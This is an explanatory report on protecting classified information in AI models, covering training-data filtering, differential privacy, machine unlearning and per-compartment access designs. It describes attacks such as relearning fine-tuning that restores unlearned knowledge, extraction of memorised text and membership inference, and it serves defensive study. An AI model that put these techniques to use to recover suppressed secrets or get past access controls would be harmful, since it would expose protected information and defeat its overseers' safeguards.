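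The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier attacks had usually undone those safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

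A filtered model can still use information placed in its context. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of an unwanted subject, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model might also infer a secret from facts that the filter left in.

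A model's ability to use supplied text may be an advantage for an agency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a sensitive subject out of a model's weights and give only trusted users access to a database on it. An agency could do the same with classified files.

Deciding what to filter is the harder problem. A state secret is often a single fact within an ordinary subject, so it lacks the distinctive vocabulary that helps filters find weapons-related biology. A submarine's departure date, for example, looks much like a ferry's. Deleting all text about submarines would remove the secret, but it would also leave the navy with a model that has very little information about submarines.

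A classifier trained on documents that officials have already marked might learn to recognise secrets. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16,000 American diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. A simple classifier was 99% accurate on the raw cables, but many still contained markings, such as "(S)" for Secret at the start of a paragraph. When the researchers removed the markings, accuracy fell to 86%. Their best model reached 89% and still missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

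Going by the published figures, that model also wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive cables. At that rate, it would flag about 80 million of a billion harmless web pages. It would probably do better on pages that look nothing like a cable, but this is a guess. The test also sorted cables into only two groups, which is easier than applying need-to-know rules. An agency filtering its own archive should use the markings its officials have already applied, and use classifiers only for unmarked or doubtful files.

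### Leaked documents on the public web

The cables in that experiment show how leaked documents get into training data. WikiLeaks published 251,287 of them with their original markings, some as high as Secret. A follow-up, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), trains another classifier on a cleaned set of these cables. Without their markings, such copies are harder for later filters to find.

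A marking also doesn't show whether a document is still secret. According to *Wikileaks launches publicly searchable library of US 'cables'*, WikiLeaks put the leaked cables into one database with 1.7 million diplomatic files from the 1970s. A filter that deleted every page with "SECRET" at the top would delete many declassified historical records.

Evidence about large commercial models is less direct because their developers rarely publish their training data. GPT-2's memorised addresses prove that WikiLeaks material entered its training data, but the Podesta emails were private correspondence and not classified. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that Common Crawl deliberately curates little and leaves filtering to its users. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training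 Data*, reported about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the archive.

Access keys are easier to find than classified documents. Many have a recognisable format, and a researcher can check whether one works by trying it. A developer who finds what looks like a Secret memo has no such test and would have to ask the government, which may refuse to confirm that the memo is genuine.

Officials also cannot simply give a developer without clearance a full list of what to remove. The list would confirm which leaked documents are real. If it also included unleaked secrets in case they turned up later, it would be among the government's most sensitive documents.

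A government could send the developer hashes of classified documents instead of the documents themselves. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text and that can't be converted directly back into it. The developer would hash every page of its training data and delete the matches. But anyone with the list of hashes and a suspected leak could use a match to confirm that the leak was genuine. The method would also miss excerpts and retyped copies, because even a small change to a document produces a different hash. Hashes of single code words would be riskier, since an attacker could hash the words in a dictionary until one matched.

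Alternatively, cleared staff could filter a copy of the training data inside a government building. But if they returned the filtered copy, the developer could compare it with the original and see what they had removed. The staff could hide the real removals by also deleting many harmless pages, or the developer could train the model inside the building and never get the filtered data back. Both options are expensive for a commercial model not meant for government use.

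Developers need no official help to exclude sites known for publishing leaks. This is worth doing, but it misses copies on other sites, and newspapers have quoted many of the cables at length. Taking down a page doesn't remove its text from models already trained on it. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the pages it came from.

### Differential privacy

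With differential privacy, nobody has to identify the sensitive records first, because its limit on the influence of any one training record applies to all of them. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models. S might be, for example, all the models that reproduce a particular phone number. In words, including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny extra allowance, δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

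Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in only one record. Someone guessing it using a model that wasn't trained on the record has a one in a billion chance of being right on the first try. If ε is 2, training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion (e^ε ≈ 7.4), plus δ.

The usual method is called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training as follows:

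1. The software draws a random batch of records from the training data.
2. For each record separately, it calculates a gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would make that record more probable.
3. It measures the length of each gradient, ‖g‖, and multiplies the gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖). This is clipping. A gradient longer than the limit C shrinks to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
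4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The size of the noise is a fixed multiple of C.
5. It divides the result by the batch size, updates the weights and starts again with a new batch. A separate calculation keeps track of the privacy loss over all the steps and gives the final ε and δ.

If only one report names a particular agent, that report might produce an unusually large gradient. Clipping limits its influence, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the report was in the batch. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share, because their contributions add up and the noise does not grow with them, which is why large batches are important.

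*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with this method. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each batch contained about 518,000 records. After 100,000 steps, ε was at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

To test for memorisation, Google checked whether the model could complete about a million 50-token passages from its training data. It found no exact copies and no near copies, defined as matches to within 10%. Every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy memorised a detectable amount.

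The private model was much less capable, as these scores (in per cent) show:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google said this performance roughly matched that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. The steep fall in general knowledge is expected with differential privacy, since many trivia answers appear in few records, just like the secrets it is meant to protect.

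VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy scores on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model trained privately from the start when Google released it, and researchers were still using it as their example of a private model in September 2026. It has about a seventieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, so its results are limited evidence of how private training would affect models at the scale agencies want.

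An agency would be more likely to take an ordinary commercial model and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on the agency's archive. This would protect the archive's records but not leaked documents that the model had already memorised. The archive would also be too small for DP-SGD to work well. An archive of 100,000 short reports contains fewer records than a single VaultGemma batch, so the batches would have to be far smaller, and the same amount of noise would obscure much more of what the agency wanted the model to learn.

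### A secret in ten records

The differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but a secret may appear in many records. In Google's data, sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record under the guarantee.

Differential privacy's protection weakens quickly as more records contain the same secret. Adding one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so adding k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε). If ε is 2 for each record and a secret appears in ten of them, the secret's effective ε is 20, and the probability can rise by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

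For the nine-digit number, the attacker's best possible chance of a correct first guess rises from 7.4 in a billion to about 49%, and the allowance δ grows from about one in nine billion to nearly 1%. The model may reveal nothing, but the guarantee no longer gives the agency any reason to think so.

The agency could set ε to 0.2 for each record, which would bring the figure for ten records back to 2 but would need more noise. It could also redefine a record to include all the reports on one programme. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers can't easily redefine records for web data, because the same person's details appear on several pages and nothing links them. An agency's files are better organised.

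That would protect the programme, but it would also make the trained model almost the same as one that had never seen any of the programme's reports, so the programme's own analysts would gain almost nothing from the training. Differential privacy is better suited to cases where the agency wants the model to learn the style and vocabulary of reports in general, but not details such as an informant's name in a single report.

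### How unlearning works

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The standard for success is the model that training without that data would have produced.

*SoK* (Oualha, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which completely removes the data's influence, from approximate unlearning, which only reduces it to an acceptable level. The best-known exact method, SISA, must be set up before training. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on that document.

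This works well for a document that appears once. If a secret appears in ten reports scattered at random among 20 parts, about eight of the 20 models will need retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which seriously handicaps a language model.

Most research on language models therefore concerns approximate methods. The developer collects a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well, then trains the model a little further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe several methods, including these:

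| Method | Quantity to minimise on the forget set | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log π(x) | Makes the text less and less probable, with no natural stopping point |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x))) | Also makes the text less probable, but pushes less hard as its probability falls |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | ‖h − c·u‖² | Scrambles the model's internal processing of the text |

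Here π(x) is the probability the model assigns to text x, and π₀(x) is the probability the original model assigned to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly NPO's updates shrink. In RMU, h is the list of numbers that represents a token partway through the model's calculation. Training moves h towards c·u, a point in a random direction, so that later stages of the calculation get no useful information from it.

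### Relearning tests

After such training, a model usually does badly on questions about the forget set. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may only have stopped using it. To find out which, researchers can run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on a small amount of related text and measure how much of the knowledge comes back.

Xiao and colleagues split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They made the model unlearn both parts, fine-tuned it on the larger one, and then asked it questions about the smaller one. Any answers the model recovered could hardly have come from the fine-tuning text, so they must still have been in the weights.

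The experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, but relearning brought it back to 54.6%. RMU also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 52.8%, so the developer would have made the model less capable in general without lastingly removing most of its cybersecurity knowledge.

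Other researchers report similar recoveries. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes models that fully recovered forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning on a few relevant samples. Fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when nobody intends it to. Fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not do so in *Beyond Forgetting*, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data, separate from the forgotten text, can, and identifies similar sentence structure as the main cause. This is worrying for an agency because its reports follow templates. If it made a model unlearn one Secret report and then fine-tuned the model on a hundred unclassified reports with the same layout, the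 update might bring back part of the secret, and the agency would have no reason to check.

### What newer methods have improved

Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why relearning is so easy. They found that a model's internal states vary mostly along a few directions that many different texts share. Standard unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. In their theory, the share recovered along direction k after T steps of relearning is about

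1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the amount of variation along that direction and c is a constant. If a direction has a hundredth of the variation, recovery takes about a hundred times as many steps.

The method leaves the shared directions out of the calculation, so that unlearning has to change the less common ones. In its best combination with two other techniques, the score on the cybersecurity questions fell to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6% after relearning. The general knowledge score barely fell, to 64.7%. This is a large improvement on RMU.

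The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that NPO tends to leave a model vulnerable to small weight changes that undo the unlearning. To prepare the model for an attack of this kind, developers can train it to keep the text suppressed even under the most damaging small change they can find.

*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) changes how the weights are updated. In its relearning test, one version of NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the forget set. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older ones but still fell short of retraining. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others when a judge model scored its answers to ordinary questions, but it weakened under relearning.

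A good result on a relearning test can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, some models appeared to resist relearning because the unlearning had broken them altogether. And a test covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, for as long as their resources allowed. An intelligence service that had stolen the weights could keep trying for much longer.

Unlearning can also leave a trace that points to the secret. If a model writes fluently about every military exercise except one, and produces nonsense when someone mentions that one, users can infer which exercise matters. Anyone who kept a copy of the earlier version could compare the two to look for what was removed. The engineers also need the secret documents to build the forget set, so they need clearances and a secure system to work on.

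### Repairing a spill into the weights

If classified text enters a model's weights by mistake, the only clean remedy is to return to a version from before the spill and train again without the text. Approximate unlearning may reduce the risk in the meantime, but no current test can certify that the text is gone. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) similarly warns companies that there is no reliable or practical way to fully withdraw information from most large language models.

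How much work the remedy takes depends on when the text entered training. If an agency fine-tuned a commercial model on an archive and later found one compartmented report in it, the agency could delete the fine-tuned version, remove the report and repeat the fine-tuning, which might take hours or days. The agency would need to have kept the original model and a precise record of its training data. It would also have to find every copy of the fine-tuned version and every model trained on its answers, since those models could also contain the secret.

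A spill into the main training of a large model is much more serious. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can restart from the last copy made before the text first appeared. If the text appeared once, at a random point, they would have to repeat half of the training on average. If it appeared ten times at random points, the first appearance would come, on average, one eleventh of the way through, so they would have to repeat about 91% of the training.

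Leading developers don't publish enough detail to calculate the cost of retraining exactly, so this estimate is rough. Suppose the original training took 10^26 arithmetic operations, on chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 a second in practice. Repeating it would take about 69 million chip-hours, which is roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, or about 58 days on 50,000 chips. The developer would then have to repeat the later stages of training and all the safety tests. Meanwhile, customers would be using either the contaminated model or an older one.

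Few developers would recall and retrain a model over a single leaked memo, and a government might not want them to, since a sudden recall would draw attention to the memo. If the model runs only on an agency's network, officials can more cheaply treat the whole model as classified at the level of the spilled text and remove the users who are not cleared for it. For a commercial model, they could ask the company to block certain answers, but the text would remain in the weights. If the company has already released the weights for anyone to download, retraining would remove the text only from future versions, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

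## Need-to-know: dividing secrets among models and document stores

A model trained on all of an agency's information could reveal to any user what only a few are allowed to know, even if all users have the right clearance.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes how Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem when the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data became public. Mehta worries about disclosure inside government, which he thinks is harder to prevent than disclosure to the public. An agency can keep outsiders off its network, but once several departments share the model, a question from any of them is legitimate traffic, and nothing in the question shows whether the answer will reveal information from another compartment.

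German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reports similar concerns from two former CIA analysts. Emily Harding, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a "Catch-22" in which a model that has seen enough to do its job "knows too much". Brian Raymond imagines an analyst on Iraq asking an all-knowing assistant for the real names of the agency's informants in Asia. If every analyst has such an assistant, he says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in retrieval as the alternative.

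Disclosing a secret to a colleague usually does less harm than disclosing it to the public, because the colleague has a clearance and a legal duty to keep it. But leakers are often colleagues. Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023, had a Top Secret clearance and a computer support job in the Air National Guard, but no need to know most of what he posted.

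### Whether the weights are classified

If a model's weights count as classified, the ordinary rules on storage and access apply to them. Everforth ECS, a government contractor, states flatly that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Material derived from a classified source takes the classification of that source.
2. Weights derive from their training text and may contain some of it in recoverable form.
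3. Nobody can certify which text the weights do not contain.

According to training slides from the National Academies, staff must mark a document derived from classified material at the highest level of classified information in it. The federal rules for contractors, in the eCFR, require them to carry the source's markings forward and list the sources. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest. Applied to a model trained on 100,000 reports, these rules would make the whole training set the list of sources and keep the model classified until the last report was declassified.

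However, these rules depend on what the new document contains, not on what its author read. A memo that uses only the unclassified paragraphs of a Secret report is unclassified. Training on Secret text therefore doesn't make a model Secret unless the weights contain some of the secret information.

Extraction experiments show that some of a model's training text may well be recoverable from its weights. A model that memorises only a small part of its classified training text may still need to be classified, just as a 300-page manual with one Secret paragraph is a Secret document. Nobody can read the several billion numbers in a model directly, but a compressed file is also unreadable until someone opens it with the right software. The case for treating a model as unclassified is stronger if it was trained with strong differential privacy, because it might then contain no recoverable secret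 at all.

This is hard to prove. Officials allow encrypted classified text to cross public networks because government specialists have approved the encryption and concluded that nobody can read the text without the key. No comparable approval exists for model weights, and a test that fails to extract secrets from them proves little.

Uncertainty about whether Secret text can be recovered from a model's weights is a good reason for caution, but a weaker basis for classifying the weights. Under Executive Order 13526, officials are not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need. If the possibility of recovering Secret text made weights Secret, ordinary chatbots would also be classified, because many commercial models probably trained on some of the leaked diplomatic cables, which are still classified. No agency treats those chatbots as classified.

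The argument therefore supports a handling policy better than a statement of law. An agency that can't tell what a model has memorised should protect the model as if it had memorised everything. An official with the authority to classify could also settle a particular model's status by writing it into a classification guide, which tells staff how to mark information about a programme.

There is little public guidance on classifying model weights. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system from within the National Archives, sent agencies a notice on AI. It confirmed that existing safeguarding rules apply to AI systems and told agencies to update their policies, but did not address the classification of weights (ISOO, 2026). As of early December, ISOO's published list showed no later notice on AI.

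A more specific document may exist. In February 2024, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said his team was writing a classification guide for language models, but he gave few details of its contents. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), the task force was also helping an interagency team write guidelines for the rest of the government.

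"Highest level" also understates what a cautious agency would have to do, because compartments have no order from low to high. If L is the level of each training document and C the set of compartments it belongs to, then the model should have

L(model) = max(L₁, …, Lₙ) and C(model) = C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Suppose an agency trains a model on a Secret report from compartment A and a Top Secret report from compartment B. The model is then Top Secret and belongs to both compartments. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who is admitted only to A may read the first report but may not use the model.

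### Models go up and do not come down

Under this cautious policy, an agency can copy a commercial model onto a classified network, but once the model has trained on classified data there, its weights must stay on that network. The same rule applies to logs and to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another.

The rule has a precedent in the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of access rules developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Under the model, a program may not read information above its own level or write to a lower one. *enclawed* (2026), a design for securing AI assistants, uses Bell–LaPadula as its main access model, with ranked levels and optional compartments.

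Commercial models can enter government quickly. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Before a model, log or synthetic document leaves, someone must check that it contains nothing classified. A reviewer can read a two-page summary and decide whether to release it, but can't check a model's 70 billion weights that way. Logs contain users' questions, which may be as sensitive as the answers, since a question about a particular harbour reveals the agency's interest in it. A reviewer who reads synthetic documents one at a time could miss a secret that emerges only from a thousand of them together.

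ISOO describes an "asymmetric" type of system that fits this rule. Outside information, such as public web data, can come in, but the user's information does not go out. But the same notice bans staff from entering classified information into any system connected to the internet or to another environment that isn't accredited for such information. An agency that wants to use current public data alongside classified information would therefore have to bring the public data in through controlled transfers.

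The one-way rule makes classified models harder to maintain. A developer's uncleared engineers can't freely examine the conversations in which the model failed, so they may not be able to fix the fault. Each new commercial version also lacks the classified training the agency gave the old one. Even a small adapter works only with the version of the model it was trained on. If a new version comes out every few months, the agency must repeat the training each time or keep using an older model.

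### One model for people cleared for everything in it

The simplest way to respect need-to-know is to limit a model's users to people who may read all its training documents. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft propose this as a strict rule. They argue that filters and differential privacy only make a leak less likely, whereas this rule ensures that the training data contains nothing the model's users may not see. The rule covers paraphrases as well as copied text.

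Under this rule, a model for the whole agency can train only on files that everyone may read, while a model that trains on the most sensitive files will have few users. In graph terms, the agency draws a line between each user and each document that the user may read, then looks for a biclique, which is a group of users and a group of documents where every user is connected to every document.

Finding the biclique with the most lines is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. Their software takes each distinct access list as a possible group of users and finds every document that the whole group may read. It then adds any other users who may read all those documents, and picks the biclique with the most lines. Microsoft offers a version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product that fine-tunes models on a company's files.

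For an intelligence agency, counting lines would favour the wrong documents. Suppose 600 analysts may read 20,000 general reports, and 50 of them may also read 5,000 reports in a compartment. A model for all 600 would have 12 million lines (600 × 20,000), while a model for the 50 would have 1.25 million (50 × 25,000). The method would choose the first and leave out all the compartmented reports. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users or documents, which would let the agency correct this.

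Access also changes over time. If an analyst leaves the compartment, the agency must revoke their access to the model, even if they need it only for the general reports. If officials move one training document into a new compartment, everyone outside that compartment loses access to the model until the agency retrains it.

### Separate modules for each compartment

An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment. This gives strong separation, because a model cannot reveal text it never received. But someone admitted to three compartments would have to ask three models the same question and combine the answers by hand. The agency would also have to train, store and update every model.

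A cheaper option is for the agency to keep one general model and add a removable module for each compartment. The software loads a module only for people admitted to its compartment. Similarly, the contractor rules recommend putting classified information in a separate addendum when it makes up a small part of a document. *AdapterSwap* (2024) describes an early version of the modular approach, with separate adapters for data at different access levels. To remove some data, the developer retrains only the adapter trained on it.

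*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to serve people with access to several groups of data. "Activate" loads an adapter for each group and averages their effects. "Merge" combines the trained adapters into one beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter on all the data that a particular combination of permissions covers.

The researchers tested these methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They put questions about one set of data to a model with the right adapters, then to the same model with the wrong ones, and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means that the adapters give authorised users knowledge that others don't get. For users with access to two groups of data, the 8-billion-weight model gave these results:

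| Test data | Activate: fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Merge: fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Union: fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| WMDP (questions related to weapons) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

The falls for Activate and Merge are small because the adapters interfered with each other, so answers were already worse for authorised users. They do not mean that secrets leaked. Jayaraman and colleagues describe the damage to Activate beyond two groups as "catastrophic". They also tried telling the model in its instructions what each user was allowed to know, and found this ineffective.

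In another of their tests, an auditor used membership inference to work out which adapter was active. For users with access to one group of data, the scores on the four data sets in the table were between 0.93 and 1, where 0.5 means guessing. The researchers count this as success because it confirms that the software loads the right adapter. But it also suggests that someone who obtained an adapter could tell which documents it had trained on, so the agency would have to guard the adapter as closely as the files.

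FlexOlmo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, uses larger modules that different organisations can train without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, keeps the public parts fixed and trains its own module. A component called a router then selects which modules process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combined a 7-billion-weight public model with seven modules trained on material such as news, code and academic papers. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4.

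In a smaller version with three modules, the combined model scored 47.8. A comparison model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore did little harm to performance in this experiment. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether training documents could be extracted from the models. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and ten attempts to continue the text. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt matched it to within about 10%. A public model that had seen none of the mathematics data matched 0.1% of the documents, which is the rate of false alarms from predictable text. A model trained only on the mathematics data extracted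 1.6%, and the combined model with the mathematics module extracted 0.7%.

These rates are low, but 0.7% of an archive of 100,000 reports would be 700 reports. Only users with the module loaded could extract them, and those users are allowed to read the reports anyway. The larger danger is that the software loads the module for the wrong person. The router's entry for each module starts as an average of numerical summaries of that module's documents, and training then adjusts it on the same data, so an agency that removes a module must also remove its entry from the router.

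### Gradient routing

Gradient routing separates knowledge during a model's main training. Normally, each piece of text can change any of the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the text and block its updates to most of the model, so that most of what the model learns from that text is stored in a chosen region. A developer can later delete that region.

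Researchers trained a small model on children's stories, routed the stories about forests to extra neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more knowledge of forests than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that an improved method had a similar advantage over filtering when used to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia.

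The newest version, called GRAM, gives each subject its own module. The output of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core and the other Es are the modules. The core is always on, so m₁ is 1. For each module, m is 1 if the user may have it and 0 if not. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They could then produce five versions of the model, one with no modules and four with one each, for about a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate models on filtered data.

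The knowledge score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text on a subject. In a test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic when its module was on and 0.61 when its module was off, while separately trained models scored 0.99 and 0.65. General skill with language accounts for much of the 0.61, so it doesn't mean that the model retained 61% of the facts.

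GRAM's advantage was larger when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, it reduced the average score on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering reduced it to 0.85. Roland and colleagues suggest that most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on a subject goes into the module that already specialises in that subject. This would help an agency with badly labelled files. But an unlabelled report may contain a name that has little to do with its compartment's usual subject, and the shared core could learn that name.

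A bigger obstacle for classified use is that GRAM deliberately lets some specialised text change the core. In the 800-million-weight experiment, training updated the core on about half of the specialised batches. This is acceptable if the aim is to make a model bad at virology, but not if a batch contains an informant's name, because the core is on for every user. An agency could set that share to zero, but it would then have to retest how well the modules worked. It would also have to run the model's main training on a classified network, whereas adapters and FlexOlmo modules can be added to an existing model.

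Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and don't know whether later training to make a model helpful would weaken the separation. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general abilities without harming the model. GRAM's results weaken this objection for broad subjects, but not for single facts, which the experiments did not measure.

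### Ten compartments, 1,024 combinations

A person is either in a compartment or not, so ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of access, including no compartments at all. Twenty allow more than a million. For an agency with ten compartments, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the agency must train | What someone in three compartments gets |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1 model | Nothing, unless admitted to the other seven as well |
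| One model per compartment | 10 models | Three models that can't combine their knowledge |
| One adapter per combination (Union) | Up to 1,023 adapters | One adapter trained on all three |
| Removable modules | 10 modules | Three modules together, possibly with weaker answers |
| General model with retrieval | Nothing | A search across the documents of all three |

Union gave the best answers in the experiments, but each compartment belongs to 512 of the 1,024 combinations. If the agency trained an adapter for every combination, it would train on each compartment's files 512 times, and would have to do so again whenever it added new reports.

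Jayaraman and colleagues expect organisations to use far fewer combinations than the maximum. An agency with 300 analysts can have at most 300 in use at once, and many analysts on the same team will share one. They still report that their designs lose quality or become expensive beyond "a handful" of groups, and cannot handle deep hierarchies with overlapping permissions.

GRAM may avoid this problem, because its modules continued to work when several were on at once, even though the model had never trained with all of them active. In very small models, the separation weakened only modestly when the number of modules increased from four to 20. Nobody has shown the same result in models as large as those that agencies now use.

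### One analyst's question

Retrieval avoids the combinations because the software checks each user's permissions when the user asks a question. German gives the example of an analyst covering Iraq who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The steps below show how a typical system might handle her question.

When a user signs in, the software looks up her clearance and compartments. This fails if her record is out of date, for example because she left a programme last month and nobody updated it. The model can't correct the mistake because it receives only the documents that the software sends.

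The software then searches a database that stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it can find a report on "naval deployments" even though she asked about warships. The software should exclude forbidden passages before it searches. If it removes them afterwards, she can learn from a message such as "three results hidden" that another compartment has something on the subject. The lists of numbers also carry information about the text, so they need the same protection as the documents.

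If someone filed a compartmented report on submarines as ordinary Secret material, it will pass every check, and the software will let users without access to that compartment read it. Before the agency had this system, the report might have sat unnoticed in a folder for years, but a search by meaning could bring it up the first time anyone asks a related question.

Next, the software puts the permitted passages into the context of a general model on a secure server. To save time, such servers often cache recent work, and some return a saved answer when a new question closely resembles an old one. If users with different permissions share the cache, the analyst could receive an answer written for someone in another compartment, without any search of the documents. Each cache therefore needs the same permission checks as the database, or a separate copy for each combination of permissions.

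A model's answer may combine a Secret passage with a Top Secret one, and it does not reliably carry their markings. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. *ACE* (2025) applies a similar rule and restricts combined information more tightly than its separate parts.

This is safe, but it leads to overmarking. If the search fetches nine Secret passages and one Top Secret passage, the system labels the answer Top Secret even if the model uses only the Secret ones. When analysts save such answers and later searches fetch them, the high label spreads to new answers, and colleagues gradually lose access to information they were allowed to see. If the system drops the labels instead, a saved summary can carry a compartment's secrets into the general store.

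*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes software that prevents labels from getting lost. It wraps the contents of protected files in a special data type. A trusted model can summarise the contents, but the summary has the same wrapper. The software rejects any program that tries to send the wrapped text to an untrusted model. This protects a file only if someone has put it in a protected folder.

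The analyst may then ask the assistant to send the answer to a colleague. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the system should check the permissions of everyone involved, not only the person who asked. If her colleague lacks access to one of her compartments, the system should leave that compartment's documents out of the context or ask for her explicit consent to include them. For classified information, her consent would not be enough, because an analyst has no authority to admit someone to a compartment.

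German reports that secure systems often delete the questions and answers when the session ends. But copies may remain in caches, backups and security logs, and the agency needs some of those logs to investigate leaks. Records law can also prevent deletion. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that, under guidance from August, AI inputs and outputs may qualify as federal records, depending on how an agency uses them. If the warship count informed a decision, the agency might have to keep it, so the software can't simply delete everything.

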